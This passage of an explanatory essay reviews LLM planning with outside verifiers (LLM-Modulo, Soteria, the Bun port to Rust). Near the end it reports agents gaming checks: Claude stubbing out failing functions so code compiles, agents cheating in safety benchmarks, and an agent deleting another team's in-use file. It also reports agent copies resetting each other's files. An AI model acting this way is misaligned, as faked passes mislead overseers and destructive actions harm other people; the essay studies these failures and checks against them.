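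The time limit may also have held the agent back, since 28 of its runs timed out. The direct method had help from a validator. The median number of attempts on the problems it solved was two, so at least half of its successes came after the validator had rejected an earlier plan. A simple accept-or-reject check on whole plans did about as well as detailed feedback on every step, at a fraction of the cost. This gives some support to Kambhampati's preference for outside verifiers, though it comes from one small model in one well-known domain.

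### When a wrong step is final

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that many favourable results on LLM planning came from worlds that are "forgiving and ergodic", where an agent can always get back to where it was. Their example was AlfWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments, where an agent that looks in the wrong cupboard can open another. They also reported that LLMs guessed more executable plans when the group simplified the problems so that actions no longer interfered with one another.

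For the opposite case, they cite a 2023 news story about travel guidebooks that sellers had produced mostly with LLMs. The books looked like usable plans, but buyers found out on the road that they weren't. The problem is hard to notice at home because each day of an itinerary can sound plausible even if the days don't fit together. How much harm an error does depends on the step. A closed museum spoils an afternoon, but a traveller who misses the only ferry of the week may lose the rest of the trip.

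*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated agents in a deliberately unforgiving environment. An agent could inspect the state as often as its budget of calls allowed, but one impossible action ended the run. The test had 50 tasks across five domains, and ten of the tasks were unsolvable. GPT-4o solved 77.5 percent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance with the best prompt, but at most 40 percent when it acted step by step. The environment didn't force the lower score, because the agents could have read the task and planned everything before acting. Only 7.3 percent of their actions followed a fresh check of the state, and about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Adding a second LLM call to review each action left the share of runs that ended this way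 almost unchanged.

The models were older ones, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, because the researchers deliberately left out reasoning models, so the scores don't show how well current agents perform. The rule about impossible actions is also an odd stand-in for danger. In most software an impossible action is harmless because the system rejects it with an error message. Deleting the wrong file is harmful but possible, so a checker that looks only at preconditions would allow it.

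Errors matter more in long tasks, as a simple example (not Kambhampati's own argument) illustrates. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 95 percent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Its chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. With a checker that catches 90 percent of wrong steps and allows one retry, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.99275, and the whole task with probability 0.99275²⁰, or about 86 percent.

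Most of the remaining failures come from errors the checker misses. Unlimited retries would raise the figure only to about 90 percent, while a perfect checker with a single retry would raise it to 95 percent.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, and that the checker never rejects a correct step. Real errors tend to cluster. An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again on the retry, so 86 percent is optimistic. Assuming a fixed error rate can also be far too pessimistic. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem, and with 99 percent accuracy per step, the odds against that would be about 35 million to one. Its error rate must have been much lower on that problem, presumably because running an elevator repeats the same few moves.

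The calculation also requires that the agent can undo a wrong step or that the checker sees the step before it takes effect. Otherwise the agent can't retry the step, and the chance of success stays at 36 percent however good the checker is.

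## Travel planning with outside checkers

Kambhampati's design, LLM-Modulo, tests a whole plan before anyone carries out its first step. As Kambhampati and colleagues describe it in their 2024 position paper, several critics (their word for verifiers) each examine one aspect of the LLM's proposal. A controller program collects their objections into a new prompt, and the LLM tries again until a plan passes or the permitted rounds run out.

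Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible and whether the trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and can be LLMs. The system releases a plan once every hard critic accepts it. Feedback on a rejected plan may be just "try again", the first error, a full list of errors, or a suggested fix.

People take part at two points. An expert works with an LLM once per domain to write the model that the critics use, and approves it. The user then fills in whatever each request left out, such as whether the budget includes meals. Kambhampati deliberately keeps people out of the loop itself. Rereading every draft would take too much of their time, and he also worries about the Clever Hans effect, in which someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer themselves. The effect is named after a horse that seemed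 to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

A planning system is sound if every plan it releases is correct, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. In LLM-Modulo, soundness comes entirely from the hard critics, so a poor LLM can't make the system release a bad plan. But completeness depends on the LLM, because the critics can only check the plans it proposes. When the group put an LLM in a loop with a plan validator, the system solved 82 percent of ordinary Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10 percent of the disguised ones. Every plan it returned was correct in both versions.

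### An invented trip, two rounds of criticism

Suppose someone wants three days and two nights by the sea for at most $800. The outbound flight costs $180, and the return costs $160 at midday or $110 in the evening. Meals and tickets come to $200. Hotel A charges $95 a night with a three-night minimum, Hotel B charges $190 with no minimum, and Hotel C charges $140 with a two-night minimum.

| Draft | Return flight | Hotel for two nights | Total cost | Critics' objection |
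|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Midday, $160 | A, $190 | $730 | Hotel A requires three nights |
| 2 | Midday, $160 | B, $380 | $920 | $120 over budget |
| 3 | Evening, $110 | C, $280 | $770 | None |

The LLM's first repair fixes the hotel problem but exceeds the budget, a small example of subgoal interaction. Changing only the hotel can't work, because Hotel C with the midday flight costs $820. A soft critic might flag that Hotel C is a long bus ride from the beach, but that wouldn't stop the system from releasing the third draft.

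A few lines of ordinary code could try all six combinations of hotel and return flight. Kambhampati and his co-authors admit that a conventional solver can be orders of magnitude cheaper on problems it can handle.

### Why the LLM doesn't check its own plans

Letting the LLM critique its own answers would be simpler than using an outside checker, and many researchers expected it to work because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Kambhampati argues that this difference doesn't help a system that relies on approximate retrieval.

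Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati tested this on graph colouring in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023). A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and the task is to colour the points with a limited number of colours so that no two joined points match. To check a colouring, one only has to compare the colours at the two ends of every line. The test used 100 graphs, each with 10 to 17 points.

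GPT-4 coloured 16 graphs correctly at the first attempt. When a separate GPT-4 prompt criticised each answer for up to 15 rounds, the number fell to 1. With a correct checking program instead, it rose to nearly 40. In 40 of the self-criticism runs, GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point, but the checking prompt never recognised it. In 39 of those runs, the prompt reported conflicts that didn't exist. The other run counted as a success only because the correct colouring came after the last round of criticism.

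In a result less favourable to LLM-Modulo, telling GPT-4 to "try again" worked about as well as giving it a list of every error. So did having it make 15 independent attempts, from which the program picked a correct one. The checker helped by recognising correct answers, but the content of its criticism seems to have made little difference.

The finding about self-checking is now dated. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had LLMs judge whether plans from PlanBench were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4 percent of the time and GPT-5 99.6 percent, so the claim that LLMs cannot verify plans is false for GPT-5 on plans of this kind. But GPT-5's scores imply that it accepted roughly one invalid plan in 200. If such mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would accept an invalid plan nearly 5 percent of the time in a loop that showed it ten invalid drafts,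 while a sound verifier would accept none.

Ramani and colleagues also had GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model for a conventional checking program. Accuracy dropped to 95.9 percent, even excluding the cases the program couldn't settle, and some translations passed the check without fully matching the plan's intent. So a formal checker doesn't help much if an LLM writes the translation and nobody reads it.

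### The travel studies of 2024

Jian Xie and colleagues introduced the TravelPlanner benchmark in 2024. It consists of requests such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), Gundawar, Verma and colleagues ran the loop on 180 of these requests. They used the easier mode, in which the prompt already contains the relevant flights, restaurants and rooms. One critic checked the format, and others checked hard constraints (budget, room type, cuisine, transport) and common sense, such as not repeating restaurants. The LLM had up to ten rounds.

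Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, repeated the test in November with newer models.

| Model | Study | Solved without the loop (%) | Solved with the loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | May | 0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | May | 4.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | November | 2.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | November | 8.3 | 23.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November | 4.4 | 25.0 |

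These are big improvements on very low scores. Even with the best model in the table, 135 of 180 requests ended without a valid plan, although people can solve all of them. When the researchers left out of the next prompt any rooms that the critics had already rejected, GPT-4o's score rose from 21.1 percent (in a fresh run of the loop) to 36.1 percent. Much of the trouble was therefore that GPT-4o kept choosing rooms it couldn't use. The loop did better at finding meeting times in shared calendars, where it raised GPT-4o's score from 56.1 to 83.3 percent.

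The critics were the benchmark's own scoring code, so the table compares a single attempt with up to ten attempts checked by that code. This is a fair demonstration of the design, but it doesn't separate the effect of the criticism from that of the extra attempts. The November study separated the two on the calendar task, using GPT-4o-mini, and found that full criticism consistently beat a bare rejection, unlike in graph colouring.

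The May results show a delivered plan for every GPT-4-Turbo request, though only a fifth of the plans passed, so the researchers evidently scored the last draft even when the critics had rejected it. A system built to Kambhampati's design would have withheld the rejected drafts.

### What the guarantee costs and covers

The most practical objection is that somebody must write the critics. Kambhampati and his co-authors concede this, and say that replacing the verifier with a simulator doesn't help, because "someone has to write that simulator too". They suggest letting an LLM write the first draft. GPT-4-Turbo produced working versions of many TravelPlanner critics that needed only small fixes, but Gundawar and colleagues could confirm this because they had the benchmark's original critics to compare them with.

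Most domains have no originals. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of LLM translations from English into PDDL, the standard planning language, preserved the meaning. They rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims, including figures like these, as very uncertain, but the low rate is a good reason to keep the human expert in Kambhampati's design.

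A guarantee also holds only within the critics' model of the world. In an example from the November study, GPT-4o-mini put a visitor to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in a "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". The critics flagged the room's minimum stay and a breakfast on the third day but not the location, evidently because the benchmark's database places the room in Myrtle Beach. Kambhampati's 2024 paper acknowledges this limit by calling a plan correct "by its model". The November abstract omits it and overstates the guarantee, saying the system "can never output any fallacious output".

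Many tasks have no formal test of success. A program can add up the cost of a holiday but can't establish that the traveller will enjoy it. For such requirements Kambhampati uses soft critics, which carry no guarantee. He compares this to mission planning at NASA, where each specialist can at best certify that they have no objection. The approach seems sensible for a trip, which has some requirements a program can check and some it can't. But nearly everything about an essay is a matter of judgement, so a user writing one is left with little more than LLMs criticising LLMs.

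### Soteria, a verified agent

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent system close to what Kambhampati asked for. The LLM writes its plan in a small programming language with tool calls and branches. Dafny, an existing program verifier, then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys a set of written rules. If the proof fails, the LLM gets the reason and revises the plan, up to eight times. All this happens before the first tool call.

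One airline rule, for example, requires the agent to check that the passenger hasn't flown any part of a booking before cancelling it. A plan that looks up the booking, confirms that it is less than a day old and cancels it will fail because it skips that check. An LLM can stray from its plan, and some plans never pass in full, so a monitor also tests each call as the agent works and blocks any that would break a rule.

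He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four LLMs and recorded no violations. With safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 52 percent without them. On retail tasks, its completion rate rose from 46.5 to 90.4 percent.

The absence of violations is less impressive than the success rates, because the monitor blocks exactly what the rules define as a violation. He and his colleagues also corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The proof covers only whether the company's rules are followed, not whether the customer's goal is met. Opus still failed 12 percent of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, whereas a plan that passes LLM-Modulo's critics is supposed to reach the goal as well.

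Verifying the plan in advance helped less than the monitor did. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verification raised success from 44 to 46 percent, reusable sub-plans raised it to 50, and adding the monitor last raised it to 60.

Writing the rules took a few hours per domain, for 24 to 41 formulas. With Opus, the safeguards raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. On a set of long file and document tasks, they cut the cost by more than half, but Opus completed only 18.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 30.2 percent without safeguards. Opus had broken a rule in most of the tasks it completed without safeguards, so whether the lower completion rate is a loss depends on how much the rules matter.

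### What checked the Bun rewrite

Programmers rarely have a formal model of what their software should do, but they often have tests. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. The port took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. He is not a neutral source, since he created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

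The work had several checks. The Rust compiler, which rejects many kinds of memory error, reported about 16,000 errors at one stage. Bun's existing test suite, which contains a million assertions about the program's behaviour, is written in TypeScript, so it could test both the old and new versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the suite's language a "crucial enabling factor". Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner monitored the output for most of the 11 days and changed the process when something went wrong.

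Most of this fits Kambhampati's design, with the compiler and the tests as the critics. His 2024 paper notes in a footnote that automated programming had kept to "LLM-Modulo style approaches" because it had no ready-made solver. Sumner also chose the order of the stages himself. About two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude began setting aside and resetting files that other copies were working on, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Each command was legal on its own, but together they wrecked the work, the kind of interaction Kambhampati warns about.

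But none of these checks is sound in his sense. Tests cover a finite number of cases, and a compiler doesn't check whether a program does what its users need. The port was still good enough to use. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on it since the 17 June release and that "barely anyone noticed"; Willison (2026) found traces of the new version in his own copy in July. Kambhampati's 2024 paper would have limited LLM critics to matters of style, but the Claude reviewers caught real bugs in code that had compiled, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

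On balance, the case supports Kambhampati's view on outside checks but counts against the idea that long autonomous work needs a formal guarantee. However, the conditions were favourable, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, and this project started with a million assertions already written, which is rare.

### Passing the check without doing the task

At one stage of the port, Claude got code to compile by replacing the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

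Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Agents have also cheated in tests outside Gray Swan. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks.

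A critic that measured only free space would have accepted the deletion. LLM-Modulo can protect against this only if someone has written the missing constraint, and its loop may make matters worse, since each objection gives the LLM more information about what the critic tests. The difference in how often models cheat therefore matters when choosing one for such a system. An incomplete test suite may be tolerable if the agent cheats in one run out of 125, but if it cheats in most runs, a passed test is weak evidence that it has done the task.
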